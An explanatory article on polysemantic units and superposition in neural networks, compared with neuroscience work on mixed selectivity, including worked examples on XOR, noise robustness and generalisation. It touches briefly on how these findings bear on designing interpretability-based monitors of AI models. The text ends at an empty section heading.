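# Is polysemanticity a defect or a computational resource, and what follows for monitoring AI models?

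## What is a polysemantic unit?

A polysemantic unit is a part of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. In 2024, Dreyer and colleagues found a unit in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to pictures of lipstick and of wild boars. Another responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats both as typical polysemantic units. Language models have them too. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

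Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, have mostly regarded these units as a nuisance. Neuroscientists have found brain cells with similar mixed responses, but many of them have concluded that the mixing helps animals behave flexibly. The disagreement matters to developers who want monitors, which are programs that read a model's internal activity while it works and raise an alarm at signs of deception or misuse. The right design for a monitor depends partly on why the mixing is there.

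### Units, features and the tools for reading them

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A unit is one position in such a list. Much of the literature calls it a "neuron", but "unit" avoids confusion when brain cells are also discussed. A unit's activation is the number at its position for a given input. A layer's activations together form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

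A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses the working assumption that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the layer's vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. For two features with strengths f₁ and f₂ and directions w₁ and w₂, the vector is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. The assumption has known exceptions. For example, language models seem to place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the assumption is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

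Researchers in this debate often use two tools to find features. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property that researchers have named in advance. It usually compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without researchers having to name properties first, to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature that the model uses.

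Barez and colleagues count a unit as polysemantic if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing those activations alters the model's behaviour with respect to both. A monosemantic unit responds to only one concept. In practice, researchers usually apply a looser test. Black and colleagues describe them looking at the inputs that activate a unit most and noticing that these fall into separate groups. This shows what the unit responds to, but not whether the rest of the network uses that response.

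### Two features on rotated axes

A polysemantic unit does not necessarily mean that the network has run out of room. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why.

Take a layer with two units and two features, "French" with strength f and "mentions a dog" with strength d. Suppose at first that unit 1 carries only French and unit 2 only dogs, so that both are monosemantic. Now turn both feature directions by 45 degrees. The activations become:

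- unit 1 = (f − d) / √2
- unit 2 = (f + d) / √2

Both units now respond to both features, so anyone who catalogued them by their strongest inputs would call them polysemantic. But the network has lost no information. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives f exactly, and subtracting unit 1 from unit 2 and dividing by √2 gives d. For example, a text with f = 2 and d = 1 produces activations of about 0.71 and 2.12, from which these calculations recover 2 and 1. The feature directions are still at right angles, so neither feature affects the reading of the other.

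The example assumes a layer in which nothing singles out the units' own axes. The residual stream of a transformer (the running total to which each part of a language model adds its output) is close to that. In other layers the axes matter, because each unit's value passes separately through a nonlinear function. Suppose a ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero, acted on the rotated units. A text with f = 0 and d = 1 would then leave the same activations, 0 and 0.71, as a text with f = d = 0.5, so the two texts could no longer be told apart. Elhage and colleagues say that such layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture favors features that line up with units, though features often don't.

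### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the storage of more recoverable features than a layer has dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. To read a feature, one projects the layer's vector onto that feature's direction. With directions of length one, the reading of feature i is

reading of i = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all other features j.

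The sum is the interference, a false signal from whatever else is active.

Shi and colleagues work through the case of three features, A, B and C, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. The overlap wᵢ · wⱼ between any two of them is −0.5. When only A is active, at strength 1, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5 each. A ReLU sets the two false readings to zero and leaves A's reading unchanged, so the recovery is exact at any strength. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

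| Features active at strength 1 | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active together, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the layer's vector is the same as for an input with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain two or more.

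The units in this layer are polysemantic, as they were after the rotation, and listing what activates each unit would not distinguish the two cases. The cases differ in the geometry of their feature directions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of these directions, which must overlap while still allowing a single decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Recovering more features than the layer has dimensions establishes the stronger claim that the layer holds more than its width would suggest. This stronger form of superposition makes some units polysemantic, but finding polysemantic units is not enough to establish superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they add that methods such as SAEs can find interpretable directions even without it.

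### Mixed selectivity in brain cells

Neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" when a cell encodes a combination of variables. The term entered the literature through recordings from the prefrontal cortex, as *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* recounts. Black and colleagues treat it as another name for polysemanticity. The two concepts overlap, but neuroscientists attach great weight to the distinction between linear and nonlinear mixing, which interpretability researchers seldom draw.

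If an animal sees shapes that are red or green and square or round, a cell with pure selectivity might fire for red whatever the shape. A cell with linear mixed selectivity adds a fixed amount for red to a fixed amount for square. A cell with nonlinear mixed selectivity might fire only for red squares. Each of the four stimuli can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the firing rates of the cells in a population. If the population has only pure and linear cells, the four points lie in a plane, no matter how many cells there are. Adding one red-square cell moves one point out of that plane, which raises the population's dimensionality, the number of axes needed to place its responses, from two to three. This matters because, as *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, the number of ways a linear readout can divide the conditions grows exponentially with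 dimensionality.

The rotated units above gain nothing by this accounting, since each is a weighted sum of two features. Shi and colleagues also point out that every variable in the experiments has a value on every trial (there is always some colour and some shape), whereas the theory of superposition relies on features that are mostly absent. And the benefit that neuroscientists claim concerns the dimensionality of activity across conditions, not the number of features a layer of fixed width can hold. Evidence that mixing helps a monkey with a memory task therefore does not yet apply to superposition in a language model.

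### How finely to draw a feature

All these definitions assume we know what counts as a single feature. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species, even though the unit itself is the same.

Words raise the same difficulty, because a unit that is active for "bank" as a river's edge and as a lender responds to two meanings but one spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates the effects of meaning and spelling by comparing sentences that use the same word in different senses with sentences that express the same sense in different words. It attributes part of the apparent polysemanticity to shared word form.

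Whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on how it is inspected. Dravid and colleagues had the model GPT-5.4 look at the images that most activated a unit and decide whether one visual feature explained them all. The share of units judged to have a single feature fell as the number of images rose from 2 to 50. The judgments did carry information, since GPT-5.4 could use 20 such images to tell which of ten new ones would activate the unit with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But a figure for the proportion of polysemantic units in a model means little without details of the judge, the images and how finely the categories were drawn. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that random directions in activation space yield coherent-looking top examples about as often as trained units do.

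Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature. The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a model of protein folding may rely on chemical structures nobody has named. They preferred the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. They concede that this definition is slightly circular, and it is also hard to test on the network being studied.

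How finely a monitor needs to distinguish concepts depends on what it is meant to detect. For example, a unit that responds both to lies and to lines spoken by a character in a story would be monosemantic if the concept were "pretence", and it might be an excellent detector of pretence. If it were used to detect lies, however, it would wrongly flag fictional dialogue.

### Obstacle, resource or accident

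Elhage and colleagues state the obstacle view in their first sentence: polysemanticity "makes interpretability much more challenging". If each unit stood for one thing, a researcher could label the units and follow the computation through the connections between them. This method fails when units are polysemantic, because no single label describes what a unit responds to. Black and colleagues agree that this is a problem, but doubt that studying directions instead of units is enough, since overlapping directions can be polysemantic too. They look for single meanings in bounded regions of activation space. The more common remedies are to separate the features after training, for instance with an SAE, or to constrain the network so that features share units less. On this view, a monitor should watch the separated features rather than individual units, because an alarm set on one unit will also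 go off for everything else that unit responds to.

The resource view is common among neuroscientists. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, describe nonlinear mixing as a signature of high-dimensional representations that can be important for complex cognitive tasks. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that it may let a brain transmit information reliably with unreliable cells. Both papers are about brains, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to AI, suggesting that interpretability researchers could learn from neuroscientists' habit of asking what mixing is good for. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, make the more modest claim that polysemanticity may be desirable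 for capabilities because it lets a model represent more concepts with limited computing power. This claim is about storage rather than computation, so evidence for it does not support the neuroscientists' claim, or vice versa. If either is true, forcing each unit to have a single meaning could make the model worse, and a monitor would do better to leave the units mixed and read the whole layer at once with a probe.

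The accident view has two forms. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* presents polysemanticity as a consequence of elementary linear algebra, because the same vectors can be described on any set of axes and there was little reason to expect meaning to align with the axes of individual units. The paper grants that nonlinear functions concentrate some meaning in single units. The choice of axes doesn't matter to a linear probe. Rotating the activations and the probe's weights together leaves its score on every input unchanged, so polysemanticity is not a defect for this kind of monitor.

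In the other form, polysemanticity results from training. Shi and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who studied networks with at least as many units as features. In these networks, random starting weights can assign several features to one unit, and later training can keep them there. If that is the usual cause, developers could perhaps separate the features into different units without losing any. A monitor built on a catalogue of particular units would also probably need rebuilding after each training run, since chance determines which features share a unit.

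A polysemantic unit can be both an obstacle for researchers and a resource for the network. Elhage and colleagues hold that superposition makes networks harder for researchers to study and also lets a small network behave somewhat like a larger one. The competing explanations of these units are that they serve as a resource and that they arise by accident. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

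## What do neurons with mixed selectivity do for the brain?

Neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity make combinations of variables available to downstream neurons. Each downstream neuron is in effect a linear readout, since it fires if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A linear readout cannot compute some functions of several variables unless an earlier cell has already combined them. The leading theory is that brain cells mix variables for this reason. Recordings from monkeys and mice fit the theory well, since the mixing is strong when the animals choose correctly and weaker when they err. There is much less evidence that the mixing causes the correct choices.

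### A stimulus and a context

*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a mouse that learns from other mice what is safe to eat. The mouse smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds one of the two fruits. It should eat the fruit if it matches the smell. Let c be the context (0 if the breath smelled of banana, 1 if strawberry) and s the stimulus, the fruit in front of the mouse, coded the same way. This gives four conditions, which a downstream neuron with a yes-or-no output could in principle label in 2⁴ = 16 ways.

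If one neuron's activity equals s and another's equals c, both have pure selectivity. A readout that gives them weights a and b fires when a·s + b·c exceeds a threshold t. With suitable weights and thresholds, it can produce 14 of the 16 labellings, including "the fruit is a strawberry" and "both are strawberry". The two exceptions are "exactly one is on" (exclusive-or, or XOR) and its opposite, the match that the mouse needs to detect.

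The readout cannot compute XOR. To do so, it must stay silent when s and c are both 0, so t cannot be below 0. It must also fire when only one of them is 1, so a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the readout also fires when both are 1, when it should be silent. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out the match.

Now add a third neuron whose activity is s times c. "Exactly one is on" equals s + c − 2sc:

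| Breath (c) | Fruit (s) | sc | s + c − 2sc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (banana) | 0 (banana) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (banana) | 1 (strawberry) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (strawberry) | 0 (banana) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (strawberry) | 1 (strawberry) | 1 | 0 |

A readout with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of one half fires for every mismatch. Reversing the signs of the weights and the threshold makes it fire for every match. The readout can still produce the other 14 labellings, so it can now produce all 16. A constant plus multiples of s, c and sc can match any set of four outputs, because there are four numbers to choose and four outputs to fit.

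A linearly mixed third neuron would not have helped. If its activity were ps + qc and the readout gave it a weight of k, the total would be (a + kp)s + (b + kq)c, which the two pure neurons could have produced alone with weights of a + kp and b + kq. Tye and colleagues describe this geometrically, saying that linear mixing only rotates the flat rectangle formed by the four conditions.

Neurons can do this kind of multiplication easily. A cell that adds s and c and fires only when the total is above 1.5 computes sc, because it is active only when both are 1. So a brain whose first layer contained only pure cells could still solve the mouse's problem if a second layer mixed their signals. But the task requires some cell between the senses and the decision to mix signals nonlinearly.

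The theory makes the stronger claim that a brain benefits from a large and varied set of mixed cells. A mouse that only had to match smells could manage with one kind, but an animal that will face tasks it can't foresee does better with many, because it can learn a new task by adjusting the connections to a readout without changing the cells that feed it. Tye and colleagues contrast this with a network trained for a single task by backpropagation, the standard training method in AI, which gives each unit its own error signal. Such a network may need only a few specific combinations, and its activity need not be high-dimensional.

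### More variables, more labellings

With two binary variables, a linear readout of pure neurons fails on only two labellings, but the share it fails on grows quickly as variables are added. Three binary variables give 8 conditions and 256 labellings, of which the readout can produce 104. With four variables, it can produce 1,882 out of 65,536, or less than 3%.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, express the limit in terms of dimensions. Two variables with k values each combine into k² conditions. A population of pure neurons can reach at most 2k − 1 dimensions, counting one for the population's offset from zero activity, while a population with nonlinear mixing can reach k². With ten values per variable, the maximums are 19 and 100 dimensions.

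The mixed cells must also differ from one another to reach the higher figure, since a thousand copies of the same sc neuron add only one dimension. These differences must be repeatable from trial to trial. Random noise also pushes the four points of the rectangle out of their plane, so a readout fitted to a few trials may seem to solve XOR, but it will fail on the next trials because the noise will be different.

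Fusi and colleagues also argue that the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that is important for flexible behaviour, has too few neurons to dedicate each one to a single task. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled neurons there. If each neuron served only one task, the monkey would run out of them after two or three tasks. Neurons therefore probably take part in several tasks, but they could do so with linear mixing, so the argument doesn't show that the mixing is nonlinear.

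### Counting what a readout could do

The best-known test of the theory is an analysis by Rigotti and colleagues (2013), a team that included all three people who wrote the 2016 review. They used recordings of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two objects one after the other and had to remember the objects and their order. After a delay it faced one of two tests. In the recognition test it saw a second sequence and released a bar if this matched the first. In the recall test it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so with the two tests there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

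Many cells responded to combinations of object, order and task. One fired mostly when object C came first, and more strongly if the recognition test would follow. Another fired mostly when object A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only if C had come first.

The team first asked whether such cells carried information that the usual tests of selectivity miss. Under those tests, a cell is selective for the task if its mean firing rate differs between recall and recognition. A cell that fires for object A in one task and equally strongly for object B in the other has the same average in both, but anyone who knew from other cells which object the monkey had seen could use this cell to work out the task. The researchers added noise to each cell's responses to make its averages for the two tasks equal while preserving differences between individual conditions. Early in the trial,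 a decoder then did no better than chance at identifying the task. As the monkey saw more objects, the decoder's accuracy rose towards the level it had reached with the original data, which had peaked near 100%. The same happened when the team removed selectivity for the first or the second object. Neuroscientists had long labelled each cell by what it responds to on average, which would have missed this information.

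The second analysis measured dimensionality by counting labellings, which are ways of assigning yes or no to each of the 24 conditions. There are 2²⁴ of them, or about 16.8 million. The team estimated how many a linear readout could reproduce on trials it had not been trained on, and took the base-2 logarithm of that count as the number of dimensions. During the delay after the second object, the count for the prefrontal cells rose with the number of cells and levelled off at 2²⁴, the maximum. Simulated pure neurons with matching noise stayed below 8 dimensions, or fewer than 256 labellings. This is about the limit expected from the arithmetic above, which gives three dimensions for the first object, three for the second, one for the task and one for the offset.

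The count depends partly on artificial cells, which the researchers created to extend the population beyond the 237 they recorded. They shuffled the object labels of real cells, so that a cell's responses to A, B, C and D became, say, its responses to B, D, A and C. This assumes that the brain treats the objects alike and that a cell preferring A is as likely as one preferring B. The researchers checked that the procedure added no artificial dimensions. They also had to combine cells recorded at different times as if they had been active together. This ignores correlations between the cells, but those seemed to make little difference to decoding. Beyond 237 cells, the curve therefore shows results for a larger population with the same statistics as the recorded one.

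Typical cells responded to many of the 24 conditions, and the most selective cells contributed little to the dimensionality. The researchers therefore ruled out a population in which each cell fired for just one condition, which would have reached the same maximum dimensionality.

Most of the 16.8 million labellings are arbitrary groupings of objects and tests that the monkeys had no use for. A high count shows what a readout could learn from these cells, but not whether the monkeys' behaviour depends on that capacity. To investigate this, the team looked at the monkeys' mistakes.

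### What happens before a mistake

If monkeys rely on mixed selectivity, the dimensionality of their neural activity should fall when they make errors, and it did. Rigotti and colleagues compared correct and incorrect trials in the recall task, because the monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task. They used the 121 neurons that had been recorded during enough error trials. Dimensionality fell during the delay, before the monkey gave its answer. Differences in the number of trials, in average firing rates and in the variability of single cells did not explain the fall.

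Fusi and colleagues stress that a decoder could still identify both objects with high accuracy on the error trials, which suggests that the monkeys had not simply failed to see the objects or forgotten them. The researchers traced the loss of dimensionality to the nonlinear part of the cells' responses. In the earlier example, s and c were still there but sc had weakened. This is the most telling result in the study because it separates whether information is present from whether a linear readout can use it.

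It is still a correlation. A lapse of attention could weaken the combined signals and, by some other route, spoil the answer.

Kira, Safaai and colleagues tested the idea in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), using a task almost exactly like the XOR problem. Mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were black or white, and after a delay of about a second the mouse reached a junction with black walls on one side and white on the other. To get a reward, it had to turn towards the colour it had seen at the start. Neither the remembered colour nor the layout of the junction alone determines the correct turn. After two to four months of training, the mice were right about 90% of the time.

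The researchers imaged thousands of cells in several areas at the back of the cortex. Mixed cells tended to fire for one of the four pairings of remembered and visible cues, about six times as strongly as for the others. They were most common in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in spatial memory. There, a cell carried on average 86% less information about the cue combination on error trials than on correct ones. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex and in part of the parietal cortex. But in all three areas, a nonlinear decoder that combined cells with pure selectivity could extract about as much information about the correct turn on error trials as on correct ones.

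Forgetting played a larger part here than it seems to have in the monkeys. On error trials, the retrosplenial cortex already held less information about the remembered colour during the delay. To separate forgetting from failed mixing, Kira and colleagues compared correct and error trials with the same amount of information about the remembered colour at the end of the delay. Information about the combination was still lower before errors, so the mixing had apparently failed as well.

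On error trials the mouse turns the wrong way, so a cell that only signalled the coming turn would also appear to lose or reverse its information about the correct direction. Such cells are unlikely to explain most of the effect, because the combined signal appeared before the mice visibly began to turn, and about 85% of the cells that carried it also carried information about one or both cues.

Training appears to create much of this mixing. In mice that ran through the same maze without having to choose a direction, neurons carried much less information about the combination. Mixing was scored from 0 (purely linear) to 1 (most nonlinear). The mixed cells averaged 0.54 in trained mice and 0.27 in untrained mice, while shuffled data from trained mice gave about 0.2. Visual responses alone therefore cannot explain the signals in the trained mice.

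Mixed responses also occur outside the areas in these experiments. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex. Neurons fell into distinct functional classes in only a few regions, all of them primary sensory areas. A measure of how many labellings a linear readout could produce was close to its maximum in every region. This is good evidence that the capacity is widespread, but it complicates Fusi and colleagues' prediction that the areas which drive a complex decision will have the highest dimensionality. Posani and colleagues did find higher dimensionality in cognitive regions. But if a linear readout can produce nearly every labelling in every region, the number of labellings cannot by itself identify the areas that matter for a particular choice.

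### Attempts to change the mixing

A direct test would remove the sc signal while leaving s and c intact. The theory predicts that the animal should then fail at matching and XOR but still manage tasks that depend on s alone or c alone. The experiments so far fall short of this test in different ways.

When Kira and colleagues used light to silence a large part of the retrosplenial cortex throughout the trial, accuracy fell to about 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The area is evidently essential for the task. But silencing it affects pure and mixed cells together, and performance also fell when the researchers silenced it only while the first colour was on view, before there was anything to combine it with.

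Drugs can change mixed selectivity without switching off a brain area. Fusi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a moderate dose of amphetamine increased the separation between high-dimensional components of prefrontal activity, while a higher dose reduced it. But amphetamine also changes arousal and attention, so even a matching change in behaviour would be hard to attribute to mixed selectivity.

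In another experiment, mice had to adapt their whisker movements to changing cues. Researchers used light to inhibit active dendritic integration, a process by which a neuron's branches combine inputs nonlinearly, in the whisker cortex. This degraded the mixed representation, which the mice needed in order to adapt. It is the best causal evidence of the four, but the intervention also made single neurons less selective in general, so the mice may have lost information about the separate variables as well as about their combinations.

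Researchers have tried to influence mixing in people through training. *Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity* compared volunteers who received feedback only on their whole answer with others who received separate feedback on colour and orientation. In theory, whole-answer feedback should encourage mixing. In the group that received it, nonlinear mixing of colour and orientation predicted accuracy on a later XOR task, but the two groups were equally accurate on average. This may be because people can put an XOR rule into words and solve the task in two steps, which would remove the need for a mixed representation.

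### Mixing as protection against noise

Neuroscientists claim that mixed selectivity has benefits beyond flexible readout. The responses of single neurons vary from trial to trial, and Johnston and colleagues show mathematically that mixed codes can make the resulting errors rarer.

For the four earlier stimuli, which are red or green and square or round, a pure code needs four neurons, one each for red, green, square and round. A red square activates two of them, and changing it to a red circle switches one neuron off and another on. The squared distance between the two patterns is 2, and each pattern uses 2 units of energy, if energy is the sum of the squared firing rates. A fully mixed code also needs four neurons, one for each combination. The same change switches one neuron off and another on, so the squared distance is still 2, but each pattern uses only 1 unit of energy. If both codes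 use the same energy, the patterns for the two stimuli are √2 times as far apart in the mixed code, so it takes more noise to turn one into the other.

In the general case there are K features with n values each, and every neuron responds to a particular combination of O feature values. A pure code has O = 1 and a fully mixed code O = K. The smallest squared distance between two patterns, per unit of energy, is 2O/K, so it rises steadily with the amount of mixing. The price is the number of neurons, which is nᴼ multiplied by the number of ways to choose O features from K. For six features with ten values each, the formulas give:

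| Features combined by each neuron | Neurons needed | Neurons active per stimulus | Squared distance per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 |

Errors become rapidly less likely as the distance grows, so at a fixed, high signal-to-noise ratio, pure codes made several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code. Neurons also consume energy when they are silent, which is a disadvantage for larger populations. Johnston and colleagues found that some mixed code still outperforms pure codes once the total energy available, in the units of their model, reaches n²K². When they counted the energy used by both active and silent neurons, an intermediate amount of mixing was often best.

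The advantage has exceptions. In a fully mixed code, every pattern is equally far from every other, so an error is as likely to turn a line's angle from 90 degrees into 180 as into 100. Pure or lightly mixed codes do better when the size of an error matters and energy is scarce. Noise that enters before the mixing can also harm some mixed codes more than pure ones.

This benefit doesn't depend on a linear readout, because the calculations use the best possible decoder. It can remain even when only one of the features has to be decoded. Reliability could therefore explain mixing where flexibility cannot. Johnston and colleagues looked for such a case in recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys that had to categorise moving dots and, on some trials, make an eye movement unrelated to the category. No useful decision depended on the combination of the two. Yet 31 of the 61 neurons analysed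 responded to at least one combination of category and eye movement, and 40 responded to at least one of the variables by itself.

The result shows that mixing occurs without serving the task, but it is weaker evidence that reliability is the reason for the mixing. Tye and colleagues point out that mixing is almost unavoidable in any network whose units add up different signals and apply a nonlinear function. So some of the mixing in the parietal cortex may be a by-product of its wiring, and the recordings alone are not enough to tell how much.

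### Why the brain cannot mix everything

Both benefits require more neurons as the number of variables grows. Tye and colleagues calculate that V binary variables produce 2ᵛ conditions, and that reaching the maximum dimensionality takes about as many neurons as there are conditions. Twenty variables would require more than a million neurons, and everyday life involves far more than twenty variables.

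Most variables never need to be combined, so the brain needs fewer neurons. If the twenty variables belong to two separate tasks with ten each, the brain needs 2¹⁰ neurons for each task, or 2,048 in all. It can reduce the number further by reusing the same cells. For example, a small circuit might have four inputs but only enough mixed cells to compute the XOR of two of them. In what Tye and colleagues call gating, a context signal lets through the first pair in one situation and the second pair in another, so the same circuit can handle both.

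Fixed connections between neurons can do some of the gating, but the right ones may be hard for an animal to learn. Two faster mechanisms have been proposed, rhythmic electrical activity and neuromodulation. When the cells that carry two particular variables receive the same strong rhythm, their firing becomes more synchronized, and a downstream cell can combine their signals. In neuromodulation, chemicals such as dopamine change how readily cells respond. Because cells differ in their receptors, the same chemical can make some more responsive and others less. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, dopamine strengthens signals about punishments, but not rewards, in the cells that project to one region of the brainstem, and it suppresses the activity of cells that project elsewhere.

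That example shows a chemical selecting which signals pass. It does not show the chemical changing which variables the receiving cells combine, so that part of the gating account remains a proposal. If the account is right, the high dimensionality measured in the laboratory partly reflects how few variables the experiments use. A brain may mix three variables in every possible way and still be far from mixing all the variables it deals with in a day. Besides a shortage of neurons, there is another reason to limit mixing. Tye and colleagues acknowledge that representing every situation in full detail makes it harder to generalise to new ones.

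## When is the brain better off mixing less?

A brain is better off mixing less, or mixing in fewer different ways, when it needs to apply what it learned in one situation to another. Varied nonlinear mixing makes the neural responses to different situations less alike. That helps an animal that has to treat the situations differently, but makes it harder to treat them the same way. Recordings from monkeys suggest that mixing becomes less varied with practice. Cells in the prefrontal cortex mix a new task's variables almost at random at first, but after weeks of practice they mostly signal the one combination that matters for the task.

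### Training on red, testing on blue

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines a test of generalisation across conditions. Researchers train a linear readout to detect a variable in some conditions and then test it in others. An ordinary test also uses new trials, but from the same conditions as the training trials. The score is the readout's accuracy, averaged over the possible choices of training and test conditions.

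*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains the test with red and blue triangles and circles. A readout learns to report shape from red stimuli alone, then has to classify blue ones. Suppose one cell's activity is s (0 for a triangle, 1 for a circle) and another's is c (0 for red, 1 for blue), so that the four stimuli form a square. The red triangle is at (0, 0) and the red circle at (1, 0). With a boundary halfway between them, the readout reports a circle when s is above 0.5. It ignores c, which never varied during training, so it also classifies the blue stimuli correctly.

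Linear mixing does no harm here, because a readout can adjust when the square rotates or stretches. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* even links linearly mixed cells to generalisation across social situations.

Suppose instead that there are four cells and each fires for just one stimulus. The four points form a tetrahedron. The table shows the totals for two readouts of shape, where a positive total means "circle".

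| Stimulus | Cell activities | Trained on red (weights −1, 1, 0, 0) | Trained on all four (weights −1, 1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Red circle | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue triangle | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The cells carry full information about shape, and a readout trained on all four stimuli can decode it. But a readout trained only on the red stimuli hasn't learned how to weight the two cells that respond to blue, so it performs at chance on blue stimuli.

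### Bending the square

Some populations between these extremes allow both flexibility and transfer. For example, we can add a third cell to the earlier square, with activity k·s·c, so that it fires at strength k for the blue circle and is otherwise silent. This turns the square into an irregular tetrahedron and lets a linear readout compute XOR, as the sc neuron did in the mouse example.

A shape readout trained on red stimuli gives the third cell no weight and still works on blue ones. Training on blue is riskier. The blue triangle is at (0, 1, 0) and the blue circle is at (1, 1, k). A boundary that perpendicularly bisects the line between them has weights of 1, 0 and k and a threshold of (1 + k²)/2. The red circle, at (1, 0, 0), has a weighted sum of 1, which exceeds the threshold only if k is less than 1. With k = 0.5, the threshold is 0.625 and the readout classifies both red stimuli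 correctly. With k = 2, the threshold is 2.5 and the readout mistakes the red circle for a triangle.

The mixed signal therefore has to be present but weaker than the pure ones. Weakening it makes a readout of XOR noisier, because the readout has to give the third cell a weight of −2/k, and a smaller k amplifies that cell's noise. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found a wide range of distortions that kept both properties.

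They also looked for such geometries in monkeys. Each trial showed one of four familiar images, and the monkey had to release a button for two of them and keep holding it for the other two. Only two of the images led to a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images switched without warning. The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong. They then did better than chance on their first try at each of the other three, so they had evidently learned that the rules changed together.

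Four images under two sets of rules make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Just before a new image appeared, a linear readout could detect most of the 35 groupings of the previous trial's conditions, but few of them generalised across conditions. The context (the current set of rules) and the value of the last outcome generalised in all three areas, while the last action generalised only in the prefrontal areas. Mean accuracy over all 35 groupings, called shattering dimensionality, was between 70% and 75%. A perfectly box-shaped arrangement that generalised about as well would have produced a lower mean.

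The geometry also changed within a trial. After the image appeared, mean accuracy rose to almost 90% in every area. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary readout could still identify the context about 90% of the time, but the context no longer generalised.

On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the transfer score for context fell by 7 to 11 percentage points, which was statistically significant in all three areas. The ordinary decoding score fell by 5 to 7 points, but with much wider uncertainty, and the fall was not significant. This suggests that geometry matters for behaviour beyond the information present, though a general weakening of the context signal remains possible.

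Training can produce this combination in an artificial network too. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. A linear readout could detect all 35 ways of dividing the eight digits into two groups of four, but only the two trained groupings generalised across conditions.

All of this evidence is correlational. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* comes closer to a causal test. High-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement, and the transfer scores of a linear readout fell. But the stimulation may have disrupted the activity in other ways, so the higher dimensionality may not be what lowered the scores.

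### Weeks of practice on one rule

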